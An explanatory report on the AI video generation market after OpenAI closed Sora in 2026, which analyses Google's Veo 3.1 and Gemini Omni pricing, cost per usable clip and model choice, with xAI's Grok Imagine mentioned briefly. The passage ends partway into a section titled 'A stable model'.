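# Google's and xAI's AI video services after OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026: prices, promises and regulation

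## What OpenAI closed in March 2026, and how AI video is sold

A video generation model is an AI model that makes short video clips from a written description, a picture or both. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would close Sora, one of the best-known of these models. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stayed in the business. Within a week, Google had launched a cheaper model, Veo 3.1 Lite, and Musk had promised a better version of xAI's video tool, Grok Imagine.

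OpenAI used the name Sora for both its video models and a phone app. It previewed the first model in February 2024 and released an updated one, Sora Turbo, ten months later, to what VentureBeat called a mixed reception. Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, together with the app, where people made clips and shared them as they would on TikTok. A week later OpenAI let outside developers use Sora 2 in their own software. The March 2026 announcement covered the models, the app and developer access.

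### What a video model makes

In text-to-video, the user types a description and the model returns a clip. In image-to-video, the user also supplies a still picture for the model to animate, which suits a shop that wants its exact product in the shot. Some models return silent footage, but Sora 2 generated matching speech and sound effects along with the picture, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

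The price also depends on resolution and clip length. Resolution is the number of pixels in each frame. A 1080p frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a little over twice as many as a 720p frame. Clips usually last only seconds. The standard Sora clip ran for ten seconds, so anyone who wanted a one-minute advert had to extend a clip or join several.

Even a ten-second video takes a lot of computing, because the model has to produce about two dozen frames for each second of video and keep people and objects consistent between frames. An analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, whose work Forbes (2025) used, estimated that a ten-second Sora clip took about 40 minutes of GPU time, with four GPUs (chips that run AI models) working for eight to ten minutes.

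### Subscriptions and APIs

Companies sell AI video in two ways. One is by subscription, where a person pays a monthly fee for an allowance of clips in an app. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI offered limited free access to Sora and more generous access on plans at $20 and $200 a month. The price per clip depends on how much of the allowance the subscriber uses and on the size of the allowance, which a company can cut without changing the monthly fee.

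An API lets a developer's software use a company's model, and the developer pays by use. The natural unit for video prices is a second of footage. In November 2025 OpenAI charged API customers $1 for a ten-second clip from Sora 2 and $3 for one from the more advanced Sora 2 Pro, or 10 cents and 30 cents a second. Developers pay for every clip, including the ones that come out wrong, so the cost per usable clip is a more useful number. It is the price of one generated clip divided by the share of clips good enough to keep. A developer who kept one in four ten-second Sora 2 clips paid $4 for each clip kept.

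Twenty dollars bought 20 ten-second clips through the Sora 2 API. A subscriber on the $20 plan who made fewer than 20 such clips a month paid more per clip than a developer, if we ignore everything else the plan included. But most people can't write software to call an API, and subscribers had the advantage that a bad clip used up some of their allowance but cost no extra money.

### The announcement and the closing dates

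OpenAI announced the closure on a Tuesday in a post on X that said "We're saying goodbye to Sora." Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI was discontinuing both the consumer app and the API. The company gave no dates but promised to share them later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that the Sora website would also close. OpenAI also ruled out video generation inside ChatGPT, which left it with no video product to sell.

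OpenAI had given little sign in its product work that it would close Sora. TechInformed (2026) found from the company's records that OpenAI expanded the Sora API on 12 March with longer clips, 1080p output for Sora 2 Pro and a way to extend existing videos, and added an editor to the app on 19 March. On 23 March, the day before it announced the closure, OpenAI published a 750-word guide to using Sora safely.

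No service closed on 24 March, and OpenAI published the closing dates some days later. It ended the app and the website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the API, according to its help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. App users had 33 days' notice and developers had six months. Six months is also the minimum notice that OpenAI promises for generally available models in *Deprecations*, its public list of retired products for developers. Most entries on that list name a replacement model, but the entry for Sora 2 has only dashes in that space.

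OpenAI dates its notice to developers 24 March and gives the September deadline there, but that same day it told reporters that the timeline would follow. It may have added the deadline later. OpenAI has confirmed that the April closure took place, while the help page and the developer notice both describe the September closure as still to come. By October, The Information was writing that OpenAI had "canned" both the model and the app, in a newsletter titled *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*.

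People with work stored in Sora could export their videos, and OpenAI would permanently delete what remained after any final export period. They could spend leftover credits on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI's stated reason was demand for computing power. "As we focus and compute demand grows", the spokesperson said, the Sora research team would work on simulating the physical world, with robotics as the goal. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said that "we need to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies, according to Boing Boing. A week before the announcement, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company could not let itself be "distracted by side quests", eMarketer reported.

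Journalists offered further reasons. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026), The Wall Street Journal tied the decision to OpenAI's wish to concentrate on business customers and coding before a stock market listing, which could come as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. A second Journal report described lost users, copyright trouble and a worry inside OpenAI that low-quality clips would damage the brand. In its summary of that report, The Decoder treated competition from Anthropic, whose coding tools were winning business customers, as the decisive factor.

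Axios argued in *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) that closing Sora also removed a category of legal risk before a stock market listing. OpenAI had already restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson, but only after protests from their families' estates and an actors' union (AP, 2026). The link between these disputes and the closure is Axios' inference, and OpenAI did not give them as a reason.

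The loss of users is much better documented. Sora reached first place in Apple's App Store and then fell to 126th. The analytics firm Appfigures recorded 32% fewer new downloads in December 2025 than in November, although most apps do well in December. According to the Journal, daily users peaked at about 1 million and then dropped below 500,000. This decline makes OpenAI's own explanation easier to believe, though still incomplete, because a company short of chips has good reason to move them away from an app that has lost about half its daily users.

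### What Sora cost to run

Two figures circulate for Sora's daily cost, about $15 million and about $1 million, but they are estimates of different things.

The larger one comes from Forbes, which published it in November 2025, when the app was about six weeks old. OpenAI declined to share usage data, so Forbes worked from assumptions:

- 4.5 million app users × 25% who post × 10 videos a day = about 11.3 million videos a day
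- 11.3 million videos × $1.30 each = nearly $15 million a day, or about $5.4 billion a year

The Cantor Fitzgerald analyst based the $1.30 on 40 minutes of GPU time at just under $2 an hour. The figures on posting habits came from an analyst at SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Forbes counted only videos that people posted, so including drafts and blocked clips would raise the total. Forbes also did not subtract what users paid.

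The smaller figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report published after the announcement. Kotaku quotes the report as saying that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day", a claim attributed to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. A loss is calculated after revenue, so Sora's costs were presumably somewhat higher. Some outlets, including The Decoder, blurred this difference by writing that Sora was "costing" that much.

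| | Forbes | Wall Street Journal, as Kotaku quotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per day | Nearly $15 million | About $1 million |
| What it measures | Computing cost of posted videos, before any revenue | Loss, after any revenue |
| Basis | Analysts' assumptions about use and chip time | One unnamed source |
| When published | November 2025, soon after launch | After the March 2026 announcement |

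Revenue probably doesn't explain the gap, because Sora would have had to bring in about $14 million a day, roughly a quarter of the $20 billion a year that OpenAI was then projecting for the whole company. More likely, people made fewer videos than Forbes assumed. Its assumptions imply that about 1.1 million people each posted ten videos a day, which is more people than the Journal reports for Sora's peak daily audience. With the later audience of 500,000, a cost of $1 million a day works out at $2 a person, or about one and a half clips each at $1.30, which is much more believable.

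The Journal's figure, though thinly sourced, is therefore the better guide to what OpenAI was losing when it decided to close Sora. The Forbes figure is best read as a high estimate for the launch period, but Semafor repeated it in the present tense the day after the announcement, in *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026).

The $1.30 estimate matters to buyers too. OpenAI charged API customers $1 for a standard Sora 2 clip, so if the estimate is right, it may have sold some clips below cost. This is far from certain, because the estimate depends on the mix of models and Sora 2 Pro was more expensive. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, had said in October 2025 that the economics were "completely unsustainable". A low price per second can reflect a cheaper way to make video, or a subsidy that the company can withdraw whenever it likes.

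### The Disney deal

The closure also ended an agreement with Disney. In December 2025 Disney had announced a three-year licence that would let Sora users make clips with more than 200 of its characters, and said that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, subject to final contracts and board approval. Disney never made the investment. The deal was still unfinalised when OpenAI pulled out, according to Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora*, and a source told Axios that no money ever changed hands. PetaPixel wrote in its headline that OpenAI had lost the investment, although OpenAI had never received it, and Kotaku described the $1 billion as payment for services, although Disney had planned to buy a stake. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares,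 so there was no cash fee for the characters either.

### Google and xAI in the same week

*Why Sora failed* (2026), by the investment research firm Sacra, argues that three rivals had overtaken OpenAI in video models before it closed Sora: Google with Veo, and the Chinese companies ByteDance with Seedance and Kuaishou with Kling. Each rival owns a large video service, such as Google's YouTube, which gives it a huge supply of new footage to train on. OpenAI had to get such footage through deals with other companies.

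Google offered Veo to users of its Gemini app and to developers through an API. The current version in March 2026 was Veo 3.1, which came in three grades once Google added Lite. The grades, from cheapest to most expensive, were Lite, Fast and Standard.

xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Its Grok Imagine produces both still images and short videos, and people could reach it in the Grok app, on Musk's social network X, or through an API. The company's name needs a word of explanation. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, the month before OpenAI's announcement, and by November the AI business was going by the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. Articles from different months may therefore name different companies for the same product (it is xAI throughout here).

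## How to work out what a clip costs on Veo 3.1 Lite and Fast

Google charges developers for Veo by the second of finished video, so the price of a clip is the price per second multiplied by its length. On Veo 3.1 Lite, which Google launched on 31 March 2026, an eight-second clip at 720p costs 40 cents. The same clip cost $1.20 on Veo 3.1 Fast until 7 April, when Google cut the price to 80 cents. A buyer who throws away half the clips pays double for each one kept, so Lite can cost more than Fast per usable clip if the buyer throws away enough of its clips.

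### What Lite can and can't make

Veo 3.1 Lite makes video from a written description or a still picture, according to Google's developer post *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*. Clips can be landscape (16:9) or portrait (9:16), at 720p or 1080p, and last four, six or eight seconds. From launch day, developers with a paid account could use Lite through the Gemini API, Google's service for outside developers, or in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. Android Authority's *Google introduces a new video generation model as OpenAI shutters Sora app* (2026) reports that Lite wasn't available in the Gemini app.

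Lite and Fast offer 1080p only for eight-second clips, according to Google's technical guide, *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, although the launch post listed lengths and resolutions as if developers could combine them freely. A developer who needs four seconds at 1080p therefore has to buy eight and trim them, which costs 64 cents on Lite, compared with 20 cents for four seconds at 720p. Google Cloud, the company's separate service for businesses, also sells Veo. Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1* lists the same three lengths without tying them to a resolution, so its customers should test a short 1080p clip before budgeting for one.

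Lite can't make 4K video or extend a clip. Fast and Standard can extend a finished Veo clip by continuing the action from its last second, but only at 720p. Anyone who wants a one-minute advert from Lite has to join separate clips. Lite accepts a chosen first and last frame, so a developer can start each clip from the final frame of the one before. This keeps the picture continuous, but the model has to infer how things were moving from a single still frame.

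Google's documentation is inconsistent about which image features Lite supports. Fast and Standard accept up to three reference images, which keep a person or product looking the same throughout a clip. One row of the guide marks this feature as unavailable on Lite, while another gives the clip length Lite requires when using it. Google Cloud lists image input as unsupported on Lite but also gives a maximum image size. *Veo 3.1 Lite preview*, the model's page for Gemini API users, lists both text and images as inputs, as does the launch post. A shop can run a 20-cent test to find out whether Lite will animate its product photos.

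According to the guide, each request to the Gemini API returns one clip, always with sound. If its safety filters or an audio fault block a clip, Google doesn't charge for it. Google deletes finished clips from its servers after two days, so a developer who forgets to download one has to pay for another.

### Prices before and after 7 April

On 26 March, five days before the launch, Google listed Fast at 15 cents a second for both 720p and 1080p, and didn't yet list Lite. The table combines that list with the prices Google was charging in August 2026. The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half* gave the same figures at launch.

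| Price per second, with sound | Lite | Fast before 7 April | Fast from 7 April | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720p | $0.05 | $0.15 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| 1080p | $0.08 | $0.15 | $0.12 | $0.40 |
| 4K | Not offered | $0.35 | $0.30 | $0.60 |

On 7 April Google cut the price of Fast by a third at 720p, 20% at 1080p and 14% at 4K, but did not change Standard's prices. Fast customers had paid the same for 1080p as for 720p, and since the cut have paid 20% more for 1080p. On Lite, 1080p costs 60% more than 720p. On Standard the two cost the same, so the only reasons to choose 720p are a shorter wait, a shorter clip or a plan to extend the clip.

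At 720p, Fast now costs the same 10 cents a second that OpenAI charged for Sora 2 in November 2025, and Lite costs half as much. (Gemini Omni Flash, Google's newer video model, also costs about 10 cents.)

### From seconds to clips

For an eight-second clip, every price in the table goes up eightfold:

| Eight-second clips, with sound | One at 720p | 1,000 at 720p | One at 1080p | 1,000 at 1080p |
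|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $0.40 | $400 | $0.64 | $640 |
| Fast before 7 April | $1.20 | $1,200 | $1.20 | $1,200 |
| Fast from 7 April | $0.80 | $800 | $0.96 | $960 |
| Standard | $3.20 | $3,200 | $3.20 | $3,200 |

Where Google allows shorter clips, they cost proportionally less. A thousand four-second clips at 720p cost $200 on Lite, $400 on Fast at the new price and $1,600 on Standard. A one-minute video takes eight eight-second clips, which leaves four seconds unused. At 720p, those clips cost $3.20 on Lite, $6.40 on Fast and $25.60 on Standard if none has to be regenerated.

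That last condition almost never holds, and so these are prices for clips generated, not for clips that anyone would use.

### The cost per usable clip

To get the cost per usable clip, we divide the price of one clip by the share kept. For clips of s seconds at p dollars a second, of which the developer keeps a share k, that gives:

cost per usable clip = p × s ÷ k

If clips are eight seconds long at 720p and one in four is good enough to keep, each usable clip costs $1.60 on Lite, $3.20 on Fast and $12.80 on Standard. Lite would always be the cheapest if all three versions produced the same share of usable clips. Presumably Lite's share is lower, or nobody would have a reason to buy the more expensive versions. To choose between them, a buyer needs to know how far Lite's share can fall below the others' before its usable clips cost more than theirs.

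Write k(Lite) and k(Fast) for the two shares. At 720p, with the prices in force since 7 April, Lite is cheaper per usable clip when

0.05 × s ÷ k(Lite) < 0.10 × s ÷ k(Fast)

The length s appears on both sides and cancels. Rearranging gives

k(Lite) ÷ k(Fast) > 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 1/2

Lite therefore wins at 720p only if its share kept is more than half of Fast's. At 1080p the same steps give 0.08 ÷ 0.12, so its share has to be more than two thirds of Fast's. The break-even point is always just the ratio of the two prices:

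| Lite is cheaper per usable clip if its share kept is more than | At 720p | At 1080p |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with Fast before 7 April | 33% of Fast's | 53% of Fast's |
| Compared with Fast from 7 April | 50% of Fast's | 67% of Fast's |
| Compared with Standard | 12.5% of Standard's | 20% of Standard's |

If a developer keeps 60% of clips from Fast and 40% from Lite, a usable eight-second clip at 720p costs $1.33 on Fast and $1.00 on Lite. At 1080p it costs $1.60 on both, because Lite's price and the share of its clips the developer keeps are both two thirds of Fast's. Google took away much of Lite's advantage by cutting the price of Fast a week after launching Lite. Before the cut, the same developer would have paid $2.00 per usable clip on Fast at either resolution, and Lite would have been the obvious choice.

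Because no model can produce more than 100% usable clips, a developer can sometimes rule out a more expensive model without testing it. If more than half of Lite's 720p clips are usable, Fast can't be cheaper per usable clip, even if it never fails. The same is true of Standard if more than one in eight of Lite's 720p clips are usable. The reason to pay for Standard must then be that its best clips are better than anything Lite makes, or that the job needs 4K or extension, though Fast offers both for less.

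The formula leaves out the cost of reviewing clips. If a reviewer paid $20 an hour spends a minute on each one, that adds 33 cents to every clip generated, whether or not anyone keeps it. An eight-second clip at 720p then costs 73 cents on Lite and $1.13 on Fast. For Lite to match Fast's cost per usable clip, its share of usable clips has to be at least 65% of Fast's, rather than 50%. The more checking each clip needs, the less the difference in Google's prices matters. A developer whose app sends clips straight to users has no reviewer to pay, but a bad clip may annoy a customer or lead to a request for another try.

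### How to measure the share kept

Google gave no guidance on what share of each model's clips will be usable. The Decoder noted at the launch that the company didn't specify how the three versions differ in quality. A buyer can only find out by running the same prompts through both models and counting the usable clips.

A small test may not show which model is cheaper. Suppose a developer makes 50 clips on each model and keeps 20 from Lite and 30 from Fast. Lite's keep rate divided by Fast's is 0.67, which favours Lite because it is above the break-even point of 0.5 at 720p. But the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the result) runs from about 0.44 to 1.0, so Fast could still be cheaper. With 200 clips on each model and the same keep rates, the range narrows to about 0.54 to 0.82, and Lite is probably cheaper. At the new prices, the larger test costs $240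 for eight-second clips at 720p, which is worth paying before an order of many thousands of clips but not before an order of 100.

The test should count only clips that Google charges for. Blocked clips are free on the Gemini API, so counting them as failures would make the cost per usable clip look higher than it is. They still take time, though. Google says each request takes between 11 seconds and six minutes, with the longest waits at busy hours.

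Some prompts are also much harder than others, which an average success rate doesn't show. Lite might handle a slowly turning shoe nearly every time but hardly ever manage a conversation between two people. A buyer can therefore choose the model prompt by prompt. By the break-even rule, another try on Lite at 720p is worth its 40 cents if its chance of success is more than half of Fast's on the same prompt. After several failures in a row, Lite's chance is probably lower than that, and it makes sense to send the prompt to Fast.

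Google has also suggested using Lite to try out ideas, and its launch post presented the model with a demonstration app for refining a video step by step. Ten four-second drafts at 720p cost $2.00 on Lite. Adding one eight-second final clip at 1080p on Standard brings the total to $5.20, while making the drafts and the final clip entirely on Standard costs $19.20. This saves money only if the finished prompt also works on Standard. A developer can reuse the prompt there but not the draft clip, and the final version may need several attempts.

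### Is Lite less than half the price of Fast?

In the launch post, Google wrote that Lite came "at less than 50% of the cost of Veo 3.1 Fast". The price table shows where that was true:

- At 720p on the day of the launch, Lite cost 33% of the price of Fast, so the claim was correct.
- At 1080p on the same day, it cost 53%, so the claim was wrong.
- At 720p since 7 April, it has cost exactly 50%, which is half and not less than half.
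- At 1080p since 7 April, it has cost 67%.

The claim was therefore true only at the default resolution, and only for a week. Google knew that it would expire, because it announced the cut to Fast in the next paragraph. Google did make the claim in the present tense, and the post links to the full price list, but the post itself gives no prices. The press repeated the claim, and The Decoder put it in a headline without mentioning resolution, although the 1080p prices in the table below contradict it. Anyone who read that headline in May and took Lite to be less than half the price of Fast would have budgeted too little for Lite or overestimated the price of Fast.

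Google also said that Lite runs at the same speed as Fast. It gave no timings for either, and the guide has a single range of waiting times for all versions of Veo. But on its Google Cloud price page, Google says Fast makes videos "faster" and Lite makes them "the fastest", which suggests that Lite is quicker. A developer whose users have to wait for a clip should time both.

### How estimates go wrong

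The most expensive mistake is to read a price per second as a price per clip. In a post on Google's developer forum, *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*, a developer planning to use Standard reported seeing a flat 40 cents per video in Google AI Studio but 40 cents per second in the API documentation, and asked which was right. The per-second price is right, so an eight-second clip on Standard costs $3.20, and a developer who budgeted $400 for 1,000 of them would be billed $3,200.

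Google's price list makes it easy to mistake the price of one second for the price of a whole clip. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Standard at "$0.40 / 1 count", but the Veo table doesn't define a count, and elsewhere on the page "1 count" means a single image. One count of Veo must be one second, because the prices for video with sound match the Gemini API's per-second prices in every row. A whole eight-second clip on Lite at 720p also costs $0.40, so someone who has seen both figures could easily conclude that Standard and Lite cost the same.

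The other common source of error is to mix up the Gemini API and Google Cloud. Their prices for Veo 3.1 are the same as long as the clip has sound. But the Gemini API always adds sound, while Google Cloud also sells silent video at a lower price:

| Google Cloud, price per second | 720p with sound | 720p silent | 1080p with sound | 1080p silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $0.05 | $0.03 | $0.08 | $0.05 |
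| Fast | $0.10 | $0.08 | $0.12 | $0.10 |
| Standard | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.20 |

A developer who uses the 3-cent-per-second price for silent video will expect to pay $240 for 1,000 eight-second clips at 720p. The bill through the Gemini API is $400, because the sound can't be turned off. On Standard, the same mistake produces an estimate of $1,600 when the bill is $3,200. A company that makes silent loops for shop windows or adds its own music pays for sound it will delete if it uses the Gemini API. It could save 40% on Lite at 720p by moving to Google Cloud.

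Lite's price relative to Fast's also changes for silent clips. At 720p, a silent Lite clip costs 38% as much as a Fast one, so Lite matches Fast's cost per clip kept if the share of clips you keep is 38% of the share you keep with Fast. At 1080p, the figure is 50%. Google's claim that Lite costs "less than 50%" as much as Fast is therefore still true for silent 720p video on Google Cloud, but Google was writing about the Gemini API, where silent video isn't sold.

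Google Cloud customers can also ask for up to four clips in one request. Google charges by the second of output, so it bills a request for four eight-second clips as 32 seconds of video, which costs four times as much as a single clip.

Old prices cause smaller errors. Android Authority reported that Fast would cost 15 cents a second at 1080p and 35 cents at 4K from April, but those were the prices before the cut. The new prices are 12 and 30 cents, so an estimate based on the article is 25% too high at 1080p. Google's price list for the Gemini API can also mislead, because it advertises 50% off for work submitted in batches but gives no batch price for Veo. It lists no free allowance for Veo either.

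### Did Sora's closure cause the launch?

Google launched Lite seven days after OpenAI said it would close Sora, and reporters connected the two. Li opened the 9to5Google article *Google commits to video generation, announces Veo 3.1 Lite* with OpenAI's exit and presented the launch as a statement that Google was staying in the business. Android Authority mentioned Sora in its headline. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's developer products, announced the model on X with the words "Video's here to stay" (reproduced in TestingCatalog, 2026), presumably a reference to OpenAI's exit. Google's launch post ended by describing its "commitment" to making video generation more available, but didn't mention OpenAI or Sora.

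The evidence that Google was talking about Sora is good. Whether it launched the model because of Sora is another matter.

A week is very little time to make a video model. Google had to train Lite, test it for safety, find the computing power to serve it, set prices and write the documentation. It also released the model on Google Cloud on 2 April, two days after the launch. The job may have been smaller than building a model from nothing, because Google started from Veo 3.1, which had been available since October 2025, though it hasn't explained how it got from there to Lite. Even so, Google probably began the work before 24 March.

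The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google releases things so often. Its Gemini API changelog lists six dates with a notable Veo release between 17 July 2025 and 31 March 2026, or about one every 51 days. If OpenAI had closed Sora on a random day, the chance of a Veo release in the following week would have been roughly one in seven.

Google had also been making Veo cheaper for months. Two weeks after bringing Veo 3 to the Gemini API in July 2025, it added Veo 3 Fast, a cheaper version "optimized for speed and price" (Fortin and Odoom, 2025, *Veo 3 Fast and new image-to-video capabilities*). In early September it cut the price of video with sound from 75 to 40 cents a second on Veo 3 and from 40 to 15 cents on Veo 3 Fast (The Decoder, 2025). Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* gives the same figures for Fast. Google said at the time that it wanted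 to make building applications with high-quality video more affordable.

Google made those cuts three weeks before OpenAI released Sora 2, so they can't have been a reaction to Sora's closure. They were also larger than the April 2026 cut. Google took 63% off the price of Veo 3 Fast in September, and at most 33% off Veo 3.1 Fast in April. The lowest price for a second of Veo 3 or 3.1 video with sound has fallen from 75 cents to 40, then to 15, and now to 5 with Lite. These are different models and probably not of equal quality, but a developer following these prices in February 2026 could have guessed that a cheaper option was coming.

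Sora's exit could have pushed prices either way. When a rival leaves, the remaining companies usually have less reason to cut prices. But OpenAI had just told every developer using Sora 2 to find another supplier within six months, and a low price in the week they started looking was a good way to win them. Google also had other competitors. The Decoder considered China the main source of competition after Sora and singled out Seedance 2.0 as better in quality (it attributed the model to Alibaba, but Seedance belongs to ByteDance).

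Most likely, Google had Lite nearly ready, and Sora's closure gave it a slogan and perhaps a reason to launch on that Tuesday. It is harder to tell whether the closure also prompted the price cut to Fast. Google could have decided on the cut within the week, since changing a price doesn't require a new model, and its price list still showed the old price on 26 March. But if Google planned to sell Lite at 5 cents, it would have had to reconsider the 15 cents it was charging for Fast anyway.

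## How to choose a Google video model now that Gemini Omni has replaced Veo

A developer choosing a Google video model in December 2026 should usually start with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. It costs less per second than Veo 3.1 Fast or Standard for video with sound at every resolution, and it can edit existing footage. Veo 3.1 Lite costs less than Omni for most short clips. Google has replaced Veo with Omni in the Gemini app, but it still lists Veo for developers.

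### What Google released between May and November

| Date in 2026 | Release | What was new | Price per second at 720p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Omni Flash for consumers | Making and editing video by chat | Part of a subscription |
| 30 June | Omni Flash for developers | API access | $0.10 |
| 27 August | Omni 1.1 Flash | Longer sequences, 360p drafts, output up to 4K | $0.10 |
| 5 November | Omni 1.2 Flash | Clips of up to 15 seconds | $0.07 |

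In May, Google gave Omni to subscribers on its Plus, Pro and Ultra plans through the Gemini app and Flow, its filmmaking tool. It also made the model free in YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*. WaveSpeedAI's *Gemini Omni Flash shipped*, a blog post from a company that sells access to AI models, put the cheapest paid plan at $7.99 a month.

Developers waited another six weeks and at first got less than Veo offered. The first version made only 720p clips of up to ten seconds. *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) listed clip extension, a chosen last frame and higher resolutions among the features still to come. Google added all three in version 1.1, according to *Google releases Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 4K video output* (van Weelie, 2026).

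In the Gemini app, Google offered the November version, 1.2, only to subscribers on Ultra, its top plan, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026). In early December, the app's product page still described version 1.1 and ten-second clips. People on cheaper plans may not be able to make 15-second clips in the app, but they can make them for free in Google Vids, an online video editor.

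### How token billing works

Google bills developers for Omni by the token, the unit in which AI companies measure what goes into a model and what comes out. A token of text is about four characters. For video, Google assigns a fixed number of tokens to each second, so the bill still comes down to a price per second:

tokens per second × price per million tokens ÷ 1,000,000 = price per second

Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs about 7 cents per second of 720p video, down from about 10 cents for the first version and 1.1. Each second counts as 5,792 tokens. Google Cloud lists 1.2 at $12 per million tokens, while the earlier versions cost $17.50. The price cut is 31%, slightly more than the 30% Google announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026).

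| Resolution | Tokens per second | Price per second, 1.1 | Price per second, 1.2 | Eight-second clip, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360p | 1,931 | $0.034 | $0.023 | $0.19 |
| 720p | 5,792 | $0.101 | $0.070 | $0.56 |
| 1080p | 8,688 | $0.152 | $0.104 | $0.83 |
| 4K | 17,376 | $0.304 | $0.209 | $1.67 |

Google also charges for what the developer sends, at $1.50 per million tokens. A reference image counts as 1,120 tokens, which costs less than a fifth of a cent. Video counts as up to 5,792 tokens per second, which costs just under one cent per second. Any text the model writes, including its reasoning, costs $9 per million tokens. Bills can therefore be a little higher than the prices in the table.

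### Is Veo still on sale?

At the end of November 2026, Google Cloud still listed Veo 3.1 Lite at its launch prices of 5 cents a second for 720p with sound and 8 cents for 1080p. The listed prices for Fast and Standard were also unchanged.

The price page shows no retirement date for any version of Veo. This is weak reassurance, because developers wouldn't expect to find one on a price list, and the page still has prices for models as old as Gemini 1.0 Pro. Developers should check Google's separate deprecations page and send a test request before they build anything on Veo.

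Google's consumer page says Omni replaces Veo "in the Gemini app", and the price list shows that it hadn't replaced Veo for developers. Still, Google has released three versions of Omni since May, and Veo 3.1 dates from October 2025, so a developer who chooses Veo now should expect to move to another model eventually.

### The cheapest short clip

Veo 3.1 Lite is the cheapest choice for most clips of up to eight seconds. Omni 1.2 costs 39% more per second at 720p and 30% more at 1080p. Lite therefore costs less per usable clip if its share of clips kept is more than 72% of Omni's at 720p, or 77% at 1080p. For silent 720p clips on Google Cloud, the threshold falls to 43%.

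Omni 1.2 is cheaper, however, for 1080p clips of three to six seconds. Lite has an eight-second minimum on the Gemini API, so a shorter clip still costs 64 cents and has to be trimmed. Omni can make a clip of any whole number of seconds from three to 15, and at 1080p four seconds cost 42 cents and six cost 63 cents.

The main argument against Lite is that Google still labelled it a preview in August, along with the other two versions of Veo 3.1. Google warned that preview models may change and have stricter limits on use.

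There is now little reason to choose Fast. With sound, Omni 1.2 costs 30% less than Fast at 720p and 4K, and 13% less at 1080p. Fast might still cost less per usable clip for a job it suits better, but a buyer would need to test that.

### Editing an existing clip

Omni 1.2 is the model to choose for editing a clip that is mostly right. A user can ask for a different product, background, camera angle or lighting, then request further changes. Gerstenhaber says the model keeps the original soundtrack when it edits.

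An edit costs slightly more than a new clip. Google's price list has no lower rate for edits, so the developer pays for both the new video and the old video sent in. For ten seconds at 720p, the output costs 70 cents and the input up to 9 cents. Because the input adds at most 12.5%, an edit is worth trying instead of a fresh attempt if it is at least 12.5% more likely to give a usable clip. This is very probably the case when only one object in a good clip is wrong.

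Omni may not be the best model for editing video. In mid-2026, Omni Flash ranked first for generating video but second for editing on Video Arena, where people vote between pairs of clips, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*. That ranking covers the first version, and Google has updated the model twice since. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), the software directory TrustList found no independent test of version 1.2.

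### A longer scene

Omni 1.2 also suits a scene that should run without a cut. It generates up to 15 seconds in one go, nearly twice Veo's eight, and a developer can then extend the clip by three to ten seconds at a time, up to 30 seconds in all, according to TrustList.

The 30-second limit may be lower than the limit for 1.1. Atlas Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 Pricing*, another blog post by a company that sells access to models, gave that limit as 40 seconds. If both figures are right, Google lengthened the single clip but shortened the longest sequence.

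It is unclear from Google's published rates how it bills for extending a clip. If it bills only the seconds added at each step, a 30-second video at 720p costs $2.09, plus a few cents for input. But if each extension returns the whole clip and Google bills all of it, making a 15-second clip and extending it to 25 seconds and then to 30 means paying for 70 seconds of output, or $4.87. It is worth checking the first bill before placing a large order.

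To make a video longer than 30 seconds, a developer can join clips at a cut or, if the shot must be continuous, extend a 720p clip on Veo 3.1 Fast.

### 4K

Omni 1.2 has the lowest price for 4K with sound. An eight-second clip costs $1.67, compared with $2.40 on Veo 3.1 Fast and $4.80 on Standard. Lite doesn't offer 4K.

But Omni's 4K is probably enlarged 720p. Google charges 5,792 tokens for a second of 720p video and 11,584 for upscaling it to 4K, which add up to exactly the 17,376 it charges for a second of 4K. The 1080p charge is likewise the sum of the 720p and upscaling charges, and TrustList describes both resolutions as upsampled. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so the upscaler would have to estimate most of the detail viewers see on a large screen. Anyone who needs 4K for fine detail, such as fabric or small print, should compare samples from Omni and Veo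 3.1 Standard before deciding that the higher price isn't worth paying.

### A stable model

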